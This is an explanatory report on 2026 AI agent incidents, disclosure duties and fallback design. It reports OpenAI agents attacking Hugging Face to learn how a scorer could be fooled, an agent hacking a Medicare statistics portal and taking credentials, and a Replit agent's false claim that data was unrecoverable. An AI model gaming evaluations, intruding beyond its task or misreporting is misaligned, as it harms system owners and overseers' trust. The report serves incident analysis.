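| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April to July | Almost entirely 7 to 13 July |
| Subject | The intrusion, the response and planned changes | Seven agreed questions, mainly about the agents' behaviour |
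| Access | Its own systems, staff and records, with outside advisers | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts, 1.2 million message-board entries and conversations with nine researchers |
| Control of the text | OpenAI's own | OpenAI could remove non-public information |

The outside investigators took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. They could not run the main research model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI first gave them about 285 selected transcripts, then a much fuller set after the investigators pointed out the gaps. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that, when editing the report, they weighed the risk of discouraging companies from inviting such investigations.

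Their analysis relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was examining, and they could not rule out deliberate deception. That is a serious weakness in an investigation of whether agents colluded, although the investigators checked some findings by hand and reported the problem.

The independent report adds most to what is known about the agents' motive. According to Wijk and colleagues, many agents had already found a way to produce the required answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had never switched on such a check. Hugging Face had inferred from its logs that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's report describes them as looking for solutions online. Hugging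 Face could not have discovered the motive from the agents' actions alone, so an operator's records of its agents' reasoning are worth preserving even when the victim has an excellent log.

The investigation's agreed terms excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how it investigated the incident and whether its remedies would succeed. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, so the account of the missed warnings in May, June and July comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The investigation also did not trace the misbehaviour to its causes in training or judge whether the planned countermeasures address those causes, both of which METR wants independent investigations to do, according to The Decoder.

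In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security researcher Marcus Hutchins described OpenAI's statement of 21 July as a publicity announcement first and an admission of fault second. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, initially praised OpenAI's cooperation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Four days later he called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study, ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported. The August reports met much of that request but did not explain why on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June. OpenAI said it was still examining the practices behind its early response.

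## The Medicare portal breach and the duty to tell those affected

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI knew by mid-August but did not tell the agency until 10 September. The agent did little direct damage, and no law seems to have required OpenAI to tell the agency. The dispute that followed was mostly about whom an organisation should tell, and how soon, when its agent gets into somebody else's systems.

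### What the agent did

OpenAI trains and tests its models on research questions that they are supposed to answer from published statistics. According to the company's statement, quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the question in this case was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. The agent ran on an experimental internal model without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

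The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to Services Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes a later email in which OpenAI told the agency that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent read internal files and unpublished aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed any patient's records.

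The company discovered this while reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face incident. The same review found activity at three other public bodies. A model obtained configuration details and logs from the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. Agents used an exposed access key to query a reporting system at the Victorian health department. The material agents downloaded from the Institute of Health and Welfare appears to have been public. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the Medicare breach could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

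### The delays

Some reports date the breach to 18 June and others to 19 June. It happened at about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* counts 84 days from the breach to OpenAI's notice, using the American date for the breach and the Australian date for the notice. Using Australian dates for both, the delay was 83 days.

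| Interval | Australian dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's discovery | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days |
| Discovery to OpenAI's email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
| Email to somebody reading it | 10 September, 02:42, to 11 September, 14:12 | 35.5 hours |
| Reading to confirmation of the vulnerability | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |
| Email to the public announcement | 10 to 24 September | 14 days |
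| Breach to the public announcement | 19 June to 24 September | 97 days |
| Breach to the parliamentary hearing | 19 June to 6 October | 109 days |

OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. Some checking was reasonable, since OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. But Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability within four days of reading the email, including a weekend. The agency had the server and its logs, so it could check the central claim more easily than OpenAI could.

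The agency's own delay was much shorter, but it was also avoidable. OpenAI had written to a mailbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and the email went unread for a day and a half. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator nine days after the email. In an audit by ANAO, the national audit office, 82% of the federal bodies assessed said they had an incident response plan. Such a plan also has to cover how a warning from outside reaches somebody who can act on it.

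### The inquiry, to December 2026

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October that the company's response had not been good enough, as Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reported. The chief executive, Sam Altman, did not attend, according to Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

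Kwon said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet contact. He said this allowed the company to warn the New South Wales government about another case of improper access within 48 hours. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same hearing that his company had searched hundreds of millions of records and found no similar cases on Australian sites.

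On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its own agencies. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the wording on reporting, which asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date. Some reports nonetheless described the decision as a new duty to report incidents at once.

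Ministers went further than the recommendations. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that they announced a safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. Ministers are also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent a model's harmful conduct. The federal police had not opened an investigation into OpenAI because nobody had formally reported a crime.

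The hour-by-hour record comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November at a senator's request. At the start of December, Australia still had no law requiring an AI developer to report such a breach. The government expected to publish details of its AI standards by the end of the year and introduce them to parliament in 2027.

### Whom to tell, and when

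Services Australia needed enough detail to find the agent's route and close it. Any affected organisation needs to know the server, the time and time zone, the method, the files read or written, the credentials taken and the network addresses used. It needs this within hours of the operator having good reason to think its agent was there, even if much is still uncertain, because others can use the hole until it is closed. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said AI had cut the time between the detection of a vulnerability and its exploitation from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The Medicare portal stayed vulnerable for at least 29 days after OpenAI knew. If Burke's figure is even roughly right, that is about 70 times as long as it now takes for a detected vulnerability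 to be exploited.

A notice that an agent has already entered a system should go to a named security contact, by telephone if possible, and the sender should keep trying until somebody acknowledges it. OpenAI's email to a tip-off mailbox described a "security vulnerability", and most messages to such mailboxes concern weaknesses that nobody has yet exploited. OpenAI had at least one other route to the government. HeadTopics reported that Altman met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, about a week before the email.

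People whose data or service is involved need to know whether the incident affects them and what they can do. If they can prevent harm, for example by cancelling a card, they need to know the same day. Otherwise, a few days' delay is usually better than a warning so vague that nobody can act on it. After the PocketOS deletion, the car-rental firms needed to hear about the missing recent bookings before Saturday's customers arrived. No patient had to do anything after the Medicare breach, but anyone who hears that an agent hacked Medicare will think of their own medical records, so the first announcement needed to explain what the portal does and doesn't hold.

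A regulator or national cybersecurity agency can connect reports that look minor on their own. Each of the four Australian bodies could see only its own part of what OpenAI's models had done. An agency that received all four reports could have told other departments what to look for in their logs. A short notice within a day or two is enough for this, and evidence about the cause can follow. TechRadar reported that Services Australia notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency, on 15 September, the day it confirmed the vulnerability.

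The public needs to know what happened, who was responsible and what remains uncertain, so that people can decide whom to trust and other organisations can look for the same fault. It is reasonable to delay disclosure for a few days to make a repair, but harder to defend waiting until a journalist finds out. OpenAI first discussed another episode, which it calls the "wiki incident", after Reuters had reported it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The company said the industry had no clear standard yet for reporting such behaviour. In the Medicare case, the released messages show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. The two sides could have avoided this by agreeing when to publish.

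### What the reporting laws require

Seven existing laws could plausibly apply when an agent fails. Three are about AI: Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. NIS2 is an EU directive on the cybersecurity of important services, and DORA is an EU regulation for the financial sector. The other two, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Australia's Notifiable Data Breaches scheme, protect personal data.

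| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Clock starts at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to national market authorities | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Awareness |
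| NIS2, Article 23 | Organisations in listed sectors, such as energy, health, cloud services and government, to a national cybersecurity authority | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | Early warning in 24 hours; notification in 72 hours; final report a month after the notification | Awareness |
| DORA, Article 19 | Banks, insurers and other financial firms, to their supervisor | A "major" incident, judged by factors such as clients affected, downtime and data lost | 4 hours after classification, normally within 24 hours of awareness; an update and a final report later | Classification, with awareness as a backstop |
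| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | The organisation controlling the data, to a data protection authority, and to the people concerned if the risk to them is high | Loss, destruction, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or access to it, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours to the authority; "without undue delay" to people | Awareness |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident, such as loss of control that causes death or injury, or catastrophic harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovery, which amounts to awareness |
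| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Developers of frontier models, to the state | Much the same as California's | 72 hours | Awareness, or reasonable belief |
| Australia, Notifiable Data Breaches scheme | Federal agencies and most larger businesses, to the Information Commissioner and the people affected | Access to, disclosure of or loss of personal information that is likely to cause serious harm | Assessment within 30 days; notice as soon as practicable | Suspicion for the assessment, belief for the notice |

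None of these reporting deadlines runs from the event itself, so the 54 days OpenAI took to discover the breach would not have counted towards any of them. An operator cannot report an event it has not noticed, so a reporting deadline does little without a separate duty to monitor agents and keep usable logs.

It can also be disputed when an organisation became "aware" of a breach. European data protection regulators treat an organisation as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has compromised personal data, and they allow a short investigation first. DORA counts its deadline from when firms classify an incident, which gives them time to judge how serious it is but could also encourage them to delay. DORA therefore also sets a limit counted from awareness, although a firm that classifies an incident late still has four hours from classification to report it.

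In 2026, an amending law known as the Omnibus postponed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems from 2 August of that year to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, so it has little effect until those rules apply.

Article 55 of the Act already requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The definition of a serious incident is just as strict under that article, and the Medicare breach would probably not meet it.

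### The Medicare dates under each law

The deadlines below are those each law would have required if it had applied. For the three AI laws, they run from 12 August, when OpenAI discovered the breach. The other four laws generally place the duty on the organisation whose systems or data are involved, so their deadlines run from 14:12 on 11 September, when Services Australia read the email.

| Law | Deadline on these dates | Why it did not apply |
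|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | 27 August | High-risk rules not yet in force; no harm of the listed kinds; the breach was in Australia |
| SB 53 | 27 August | No death, injury or catastrophic harm |
| RAISE Act | 15 August | Not yet in force; the harm was probably too small in any case |
| NIS2 | Early warning by 12 September, notification by 14 September | Services Australia is not an EU organisation; a leak of aggregate statistics is probably not significant |
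| GDPR | 14 September | No personal data found to be involved; an Australian agency running an Australian service |
| DORA | Within 4 hours of classification, so 15 September if staff classified it when they confirmed the vulnerability | Services Australia is not a financial firm in the EU |
| Australian scheme | Assessment by 11 October | No personal information found to be involved |

SB 53 comes closest, because it covers OpenAI and was already in force. Its 15-day reporting deadline would have passed two weeks before the company's email. The incidents it requires developers to report include a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nothing published about the Medicare run suggests that this happened.

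Even if SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would have had to report to an office in California, which has no obvious duty to pass the report to the Australian government. The other two AI laws also require reports to regulators. The data and cybersecurity laws mostly rely on the victim to discover and report the breach. In this case OpenAI knew about the breach and Services Australia did not, and none of the seven laws required OpenAI to tell the agency. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reported that companies currently decide for themselves whether to make such disclosures, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a legal duty.

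### Failures that none of the laws cover

Suppose an agent at a furniture maker deletes the company's designs and production schedule. The files contain no personal data, so the GDPR and the Australian scheme don't apply. Furniture making is not one of NIS2's sectors, and DORA covers only finance. Nobody is hurt, so the AI laws don't apply. The company could lose months of work and miss its deliveries, and none of these seven laws would require it to tell anyone. Its contracts might require it to tell customers, and if it is listed on a stock exchange, it may have to tell investors.

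Deleting a database that holds personal data can create a duty to disclose, even if no outsider sees the data. The GDPR counts destruction and loss as breaches, so a European company in PocketOS's position would probably have had to tell its clients, the rental firms, without undue delay. The firms would then have had to decide whether missing bookings put anyone at risk. Australia's scheme covers lost information only if someone is likely to gain unauthorised access to it, so it would probably not cover a simple deletion.

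Near misses also fall outside the mandatory rules. On 27 June OpenAI's staff saw an agent scanning the research network, and no law in the table would have required them to tell anyone. NIS2 lets organisations report near misses voluntarily.

Australia's recommendation would go further, because it would apply to misaligned behaviour or an "agentic cyber incident" whether or not anyone is harmed. That would cover the Medicare breach, but it could also cover far too much. If a company runs a million agent tasks a day and one in 10,000 exceeds its instructions in some way, it would have to file 100 reports a day, nearly all of them trivial. Infobae observes that the government has not defined what counts as a model out of control. A workable threshold might be that the agent entered another organisation's system without permission, or caused harm that the operator cannot reverse. That would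 include the Medicare breach and the furniture maker's lost designs, but not an agent that edited the wrong file and changed it back.

### Early partial disclosure

OpenAI could have written to Services Australia on 12 August with only the server's name, the time of the visit and a rough description of the method, adding that it did not yet know what the agent had taken. The agency could then have closed the hole and saved its logs while OpenAI continued its review. Organisations often delete old logs on a schedule, so evidence can be lost if the notice comes late.

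Early notices are often wrong, and this one contained an apparent error even after 29 days of checking. OpenAI reported no evidence in its email of 10 September that the model had accessed credentials. But the company listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved in its public statement of 28 September, as reproduced by IT-Online. If Services Australia relied on the email, it may have left stolen credentials in use. It is unclear when OpenAI told the agency about the credentials, or whether they could have given access to anything important.

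Lawyers also have reason to advise delay. An early statement may contain admissions that turn out to be unnecessary, and in August OpenAI could not be sure that it would escape prosecution. The Australian government has partly addressed this concern. HeadTopics reported that companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties. This protection should cover the act of reporting and honest mistakes in the first notice, but not the breach itself, because companies would then have less reason to prevent one.

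A public notice can also help attackers if it reveals an unfixed vulnerability. This is a good reason to withhold technical details from the public until the vulnerability is fixed, but not from the organisation that has to fix it. The public can still learn that an agent got into a portal without learning how.

Dated corrections address much of the problem of errors in early notices. The first notice carries a date and time and separates what the operator has confirmed from what it suspects and what it has yet to check. Each later version lists what changed, and the earlier versions stay available. Hugging Face published early in July and expanded its account later. Several laws already work this way. NIS2 requires a warning, then a notification, then a final report, and Article 73 allows an incomplete first report.

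Corrections do not reach everyone who saw the original. The Replit agent's false claim that the data was unrecoverable was still circulating after Lemkin had restored the data. So the first notice should be especially careful with reassurance. "We found no evidence that the agent took credentials" may mean that staff searched every log, or that they had not looked yet. It is safer to state what they searched and to advise changing the credentials anyway. The cause can usually wait for a later version, since it takes time to establish and, as at Amazon, is easy to dispute.

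### What a post-incident report should contain

A post-incident report needs a timeline in one time zone, with separate entries for when the failure began, when an alert or record first showed it, when a person understood it, when it stopped and when the organisation told each audience. If a report gives only a date of "discovery", readers cannot tell whether the organisation lacked the evidence or had it and missed it.

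For an agent, the report should also state its task, the model version, the tools and credentials it had, and which safeguards were switched off. It should list what the agent read, changed, created and sent, and whether staff have reversed each change. The evidence should come from logs, and any explanation the agent gave afterwards should be labelled as the agent's. General statements can mislead readers. TechRadar relayed the government's statement that the Medicare system was not compromised, but the agent had run commands on its server. A list of the agent's actions would have let readers judge whether that statement was accurate.

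An account of the causes should cover failures of detection and response as well as the agent's behaviour. In the Medicare case, it should explain at least why the server accepted the instructions, why neither organisation noticed for weeks, and why OpenAI's warning took another 29 days. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for both the unauthorised access and its response. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that the investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach. The government has published the review's recommendations but not its findings, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Other agencies with similar portals may have received the findings privately, but outside organisations can't learn from them.

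Each promised change should have an owner, a date and a test that would show whether it works. Readers cannot check a statement like "We have improved monitoring". OpenAI's claim about the New South Wales warning is better because it gives a time, 48 hours, that the state government can confirm or deny. The report should also list what the organisation still doesn't know and say when it will publish again.

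A reasonable schedule would be to notify the affected organisation privately within hours, publish a short notice within days and publish a full report in about a month, followed by corrections if needed. Counting from OpenAI's discovery of the Medicare breach, the full report would have been due around 12 September, the day after Services Australia first read the email.

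## Continuing with less: Waymo's stalled cars and Microsoft's November 2026 outage

People affected by a failure need an explanation, but most want the service back first. Graceful degradation keeps part of it running during repairs, provided the fallback can carry the extra load. At Waymo in San Francisco in December 2025, and at Microsoft in November 2026, the fallback received too much work at once and failed too. Neither case involved a language-model agent, but organisations plan the same two fallbacks for their agents: asking a person, and moving the work to a spare system.

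### San Francisco's power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis in the city treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding, and stays where it is until the answer comes. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company adopted this check out of caution early in its deployment. The check had worked in smaller outages, and on 20 December the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

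Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to California's utilities regulator. The first traffic signals failed around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers took longer. Some cars stood still at intersections while they waited, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and stepped up efforts to park the cars or call them back.

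Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, people had to retrieve it. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both reported more than 1,500 stalled cars, but that is the number of stops, about two per car.

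Stopping when unsure is a minor failure for a single car on a quiet street, but that evening the cars stopped in the way of emergency responders. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and states that staff were too busy to record many others. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service, so refusing new passengers did not clear the streets quickly.

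The city's fallback was to phone Waymo and ask it to move a car. Dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's emergency hotline, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Both fallbacks failed at the same time because the fault that stalled the cars also led to the calls. A 2024 California law requires companies to connect such callers to a person within 30 seconds, but only from July 2026.

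Waymo told city supervisors that the power company's estimates for restoring electricity had been too optimistic, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Waymo also said it had not cancelled trips in progress because its protocol is to get passengers to their destinations. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety, saw an "operational management failure" in handling so many requests at once, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Remote staff who treat each car separately may struggle with such a jam because they have to free the cars in the right order.

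### When every agent asks at once

A company with 1,000 agents could run into the same problem. If each agent refers one decision an hour to a person, and the average review takes 18 seconds, one reviewer can handle 200 decisions an hour. Five reviewers would be just enough, and six would leave some slack. If requests arrive at random and reviews vary in length, the average wait with six reviewers is about 11 seconds, according to a standard queueing formula.

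Then a shared fault, such as an address service that returns nothing, makes all 1,000 agents escalate within ten minutes. Requests arrive at 100 a minute, and the six reviewers can answer 20 a minute.

| Minutes after the fault | Requests received | Answered | Waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 100 | 400 | 20 minutes |
| 10 | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 40 minutes |
| 30 | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 20 minutes |
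| 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | None |

The average wait rises from 11 seconds to 20 minutes, although the number of requests in the hour is the same as usual.

This assumes that each agent asks only once. If every agent runs into the fault again ten minutes after getting its answer, the queue never clears, and at any moment about 200 agents are working and 800 are waiting. Waymo's cars may have been in a similar position, since a car released from one dark intersection could soon reach another.

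Keeping the longest wait in the table under a minute would take 28 reviewers, and few companies will pay 22 extra people to wait for a rare fault. It is cheaper to answer the shared question once, as Waymo can now do by marking a region as blacked out. This gives its cars more context and reduces the number of confirmations they request. If a similar measure removed 90% of the requests in the example, ten a minute would remain, which is half of what the six reviewers can handle.

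The usual ratio of staff to machines is therefore a poor guide to capacity in an emergency. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That may be ample when cars need help independently of one another.

### How Microsoft's failover spread the fault

On 12 November 2026, most affected users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, lost access to their mailboxes in a disruption that lasted almost 24 hours. The failure was in the gateway servers, which receive users' connections and pass them on. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) explains that Microsoft 365 has two separate gateway systems so that services can move from one to the other in an outage.

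At 01:07 UTC that day, an automatic failover moved traffic for Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, onto the gateway that Exchange Online was using, after a routing problem in the eastern United States. Nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was already out of service. A fix in July had also introduced a defect that could make the servers hang under certain kinds of load. Microsoft's tests had missed it because they used different traffic and mostly less powerful machines. No problems occurred for the first 15 hours after the failover.

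The failure began at 16:20 UTC, as North American traffic reached its daily peak. When servers hung, the traffic system sent their requests to the remaining ones, which then hung too. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the gateway's servers were unresponsive, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) applies that figure to North America only. A separate fault disabled the barriers that should have contained the failure, which then spread worldwide.

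To illustrate with invented figures, 100 servers can each handle 100 requests a second, and 8,000 arrive, or 80 per server. When 14 servers are out of service, the other 86 receive 93 each, still within their limit. Then another service fails over and adds 800 requests a second, which raises the load to 102 per server. One server hangs, and the remaining 85 receive almost 104 each. By the time 80 of the original 100 are down, the remaining 20 each receive 440 requests a second.

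Microsoft's servers should have had more spare capacity than those in the example. Microsoft (2026) stated in its final report that the maintenance, the Teams traffic and the daily peak were together within normal limits and would have caused no harm without the defect. But nobody could see the defect beforehand, and redistributing load is safe only if the remaining servers can carry it.

Recovery was slow for related reasons. Engineers did not establish until 19:20 UTC that they were short of servers rather than facing a surge in traffic. Their usual rollback tools could not quickly reverse a change from July. Each server had to leave service, restart, receive the repair, restart again and rejoin the others. Servers that came back then hung again under the built-up traffic, so engineers had to restore traffic gradually.

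Some parts of the service degraded gracefully. Teams and two file services moved to the other gateway and recovered before Exchange Online. Microsoft also extended the retry period for delayed email from 24 to 48 hours, so business messages arrived late instead of bouncing. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reported that no email was lost, but ITHome's *微软公布 Outlook 全球宕机最终报告* (2026) reported that some messages to long-inactive personal mailboxes bounced.

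### The dispute over early denials

Microsoft ruled out both AI agents and a cyberattack as causes of the outage. The case is still relevant to agents because automatic recovery spread the fault, and agents will often depend on similar recovery systems.

*Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) listed nine prominent outages between 12 and 17 November, including a halt to flight departures across the United States and failures at JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA). Officials and companies quickly denied that cyberattacks or AI had caused them. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* reported that Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue, objected to organisations ruling out an attack while admitting that they did not know the cause. T.J. Marlin, who runs Guardrail Technologies, thought so many failures in a week could hardly be a coincidence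 and suspected a shared cause, possibly AI. Herbert Lin of Stanford thought a common agent was very unlikely but could not be ruled out.

Marlin's argument is weak without a figure for how many large outages occur in a normal week. After two dramatic failures, journalists also report smaller ones that they would otherwise ignore.

Rogers has a better point. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) reports that on 14 November the head of the Federal Aviation Administration said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related" in the halt to flights, while his investigators were still looking for the faulty equipment. A lack of evidence after a day does not rule out a cause. Microsoft's denial has more support, because the company also published a mechanism and a timeline that explain the failure without an agent. However, that evidence comes from Microsoft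 itself, and one detail changed within days. A summary on 16 November attributed the missing 14% of capacity to an unrelated issue from the day before, but the final report on 20 November attributed it to planned maintenance.

AI may also have contributed indirectly to some of the outages. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reported that AI tools are finding software flaws faster than staff can safely repair them. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked badly applied repairs to the NSA and bank outages. Hochstein found explicit reports of such a repair only for the NSA outage. A denial that covers only attacks and misbehaving agents can be accurate and still omit this possible indirect role.

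### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker could have stopped the agents in the example from calling the failed address service over and over. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms*, part of Amazon's guidance for people who build agents, recommends one for every outside service an agent depends on. AWS calls the three states healthy, degraded and open. Engineers more often use the electrical terms closed, half-open and open, and the usual cycle is as follows:

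1. While the breaker is closed, calls go through and it counts the failures.
2. It opens if failures pass a threshold. AWS's examples are 50% errors within 60 seconds, or five timeouts in a row. The breaker then refuses every call at once, so agents turn to their fallback without waiting.
3. At intervals, such as every 30 seconds, it becomes half-open and lets a test call through. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes again. Otherwise it stays open until the next test.

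If the 1,000 agents together make 200 calls a minute and the service fails completely, about 100 calls fail in the first 30 seconds, which is 50% of the last minute's calls. The breaker then allows only two calls a minute, so a ten-minute outage produces about 120 failed calls instead of 2,000.

The agents need to share the breaker because each one calls the service only once every five minutes, too rarely for its own breaker to measure an error rate. AWS therefore recommends keeping the breaker's state where every agent can read it. All the agents can then use the result of one test call.

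If a service failed 40% of the time at random, a breaker with these thresholds would open only if five timeouts happened to occur in a row. It also doesn't detect answers that are well formed but wrong. It is safer for the breaker to restore traffic in steps. If it restores all the traffic after one successful test, the waiting work can overload the service and make it fail again, as happened to Microsoft's returning servers.

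Organisations can apply the same idea to their reviewers. In the earlier example, the wait for an answer passes two minutes 30 seconds into the surge. A breaker set to trip at a two-minute wait could stop agents from starting any task likely to need a person when the queue holds 40 requests instead of 800. Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. This should let its staff respond sooner, but it does not itself stop anything.

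### Load shedding and priority

Load shedding means deliberately refusing some work so that the rest succeeds. In the example with a hundred servers, refusing 200 of the 8,800 requests a second, about 2%, would reduce the load to what 86 servers can handle. Refusing 12% would leave each server with spare capacity for ten more requests a second. Without load shedding, nearly everyone loses the service. Microsoft plans to introduce load shedding, according to memos seen by Reuters and described in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*.

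If each agent immediately retries a refused request three times, one failed call becomes four. AWS warns that such retries add load to a service that is already struggling. Each refusal should therefore include a waiting time, and these times should vary so that the agents do not all retry at once.

Somebody has to decide in advance what to refuse first when capacity is short. For robotaxis, a sensible order of priority would be cars blocking an emergency vehicle, then other cars stopped in traffic, then cars parked with passengers inside, and finally new bookings. For a company's agents, half-finished actions that would do damage if abandoned should come before new tasks, and routine reports can wait until the next day.

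Answering urgent requests first adds little to other users' waits if few requests are urgent. If 50 of the 1,000 escalations are urgent and spread evenly over the ten minutes, reviewers can answer those 50 almost immediately by taking them first. The average wait for the other 950 rises from 20 minutes to 21. Waymo told supervisors that it had created a triage system for operational problems, according to SFCTA.

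Priority within a queue doesn't help people who cannot reach it, such as a dispatcher on hold, so the most urgent work needs its own staff or servers. ITHome reports that Microsoft plans to divide its gateway capacity into separate pools for different services by the end of March 2027, so that a surge in one cannot exhaust the capacity of another. However, one pool may then stand idle while another is full.

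### What can go wrong with each fallback

When a tool breaks, AWS suggests falling back to an equivalent tool, then to a reduced service, then to a person. It also recommends switching to another model when the usual one is unavailable, and to a single agent when several fail to coordinate. An organisation can also restrict an agent to read-only access. Each of these fallbacks can fail in a different way.

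A replacement model is often weaker. It may still write fluently but make more mistakes in long tasks or follow company rules less reliably. The organisation should test it on the same cases as the usual model and give it fewer permissions if it does worse. AWS advises telling users when quality has dropped.

The two models may also share a provider. AWS's example, now dated, falls back from one of Anthropic's models to another. On 13 November, the day after Microsoft's outage began, Anthropic reported elevated errors on its programming interface, and customers who used that interface for both models could have lost both. If two models are each unavailable 1% of the time and fail independently, both are down for about 53 minutes a year. If they share a provider that is down 0.5% of the time, the provider's outages alone make both unavailable for about 44 hours a year.

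Read-only work is safer because the agent can answer questions without changing anything. Necessary changes still pile up, either for staff to make or for the agent to make once its write access is restored. The restriction also has to be in the agent's credentials and not just its prompt, because a system that people assume is read-only may still be able to write. Hochstein notes that on 13 November services at a disaster-recovery site run by Workday, a provider of payroll software, unexpectedly wrote to the company's live databases and left inconsistent data.

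Using one agent instead of several can silently remove a policy check. If one agent prepares payments and another compares them with the invoices, the single-agent mode may drop the comparison while payments continue, apparently as normal. Some of Microsoft's security checks weakened during its outage. According to ITHome, some users who opened links that Microsoft normally checks for danger could see an option to skip the check, depending on their organisation's policy. Automatic removal of malicious email was also delayed. When a check is unavailable, the action it protects should normally stop, including any action that needs a second person's approval.

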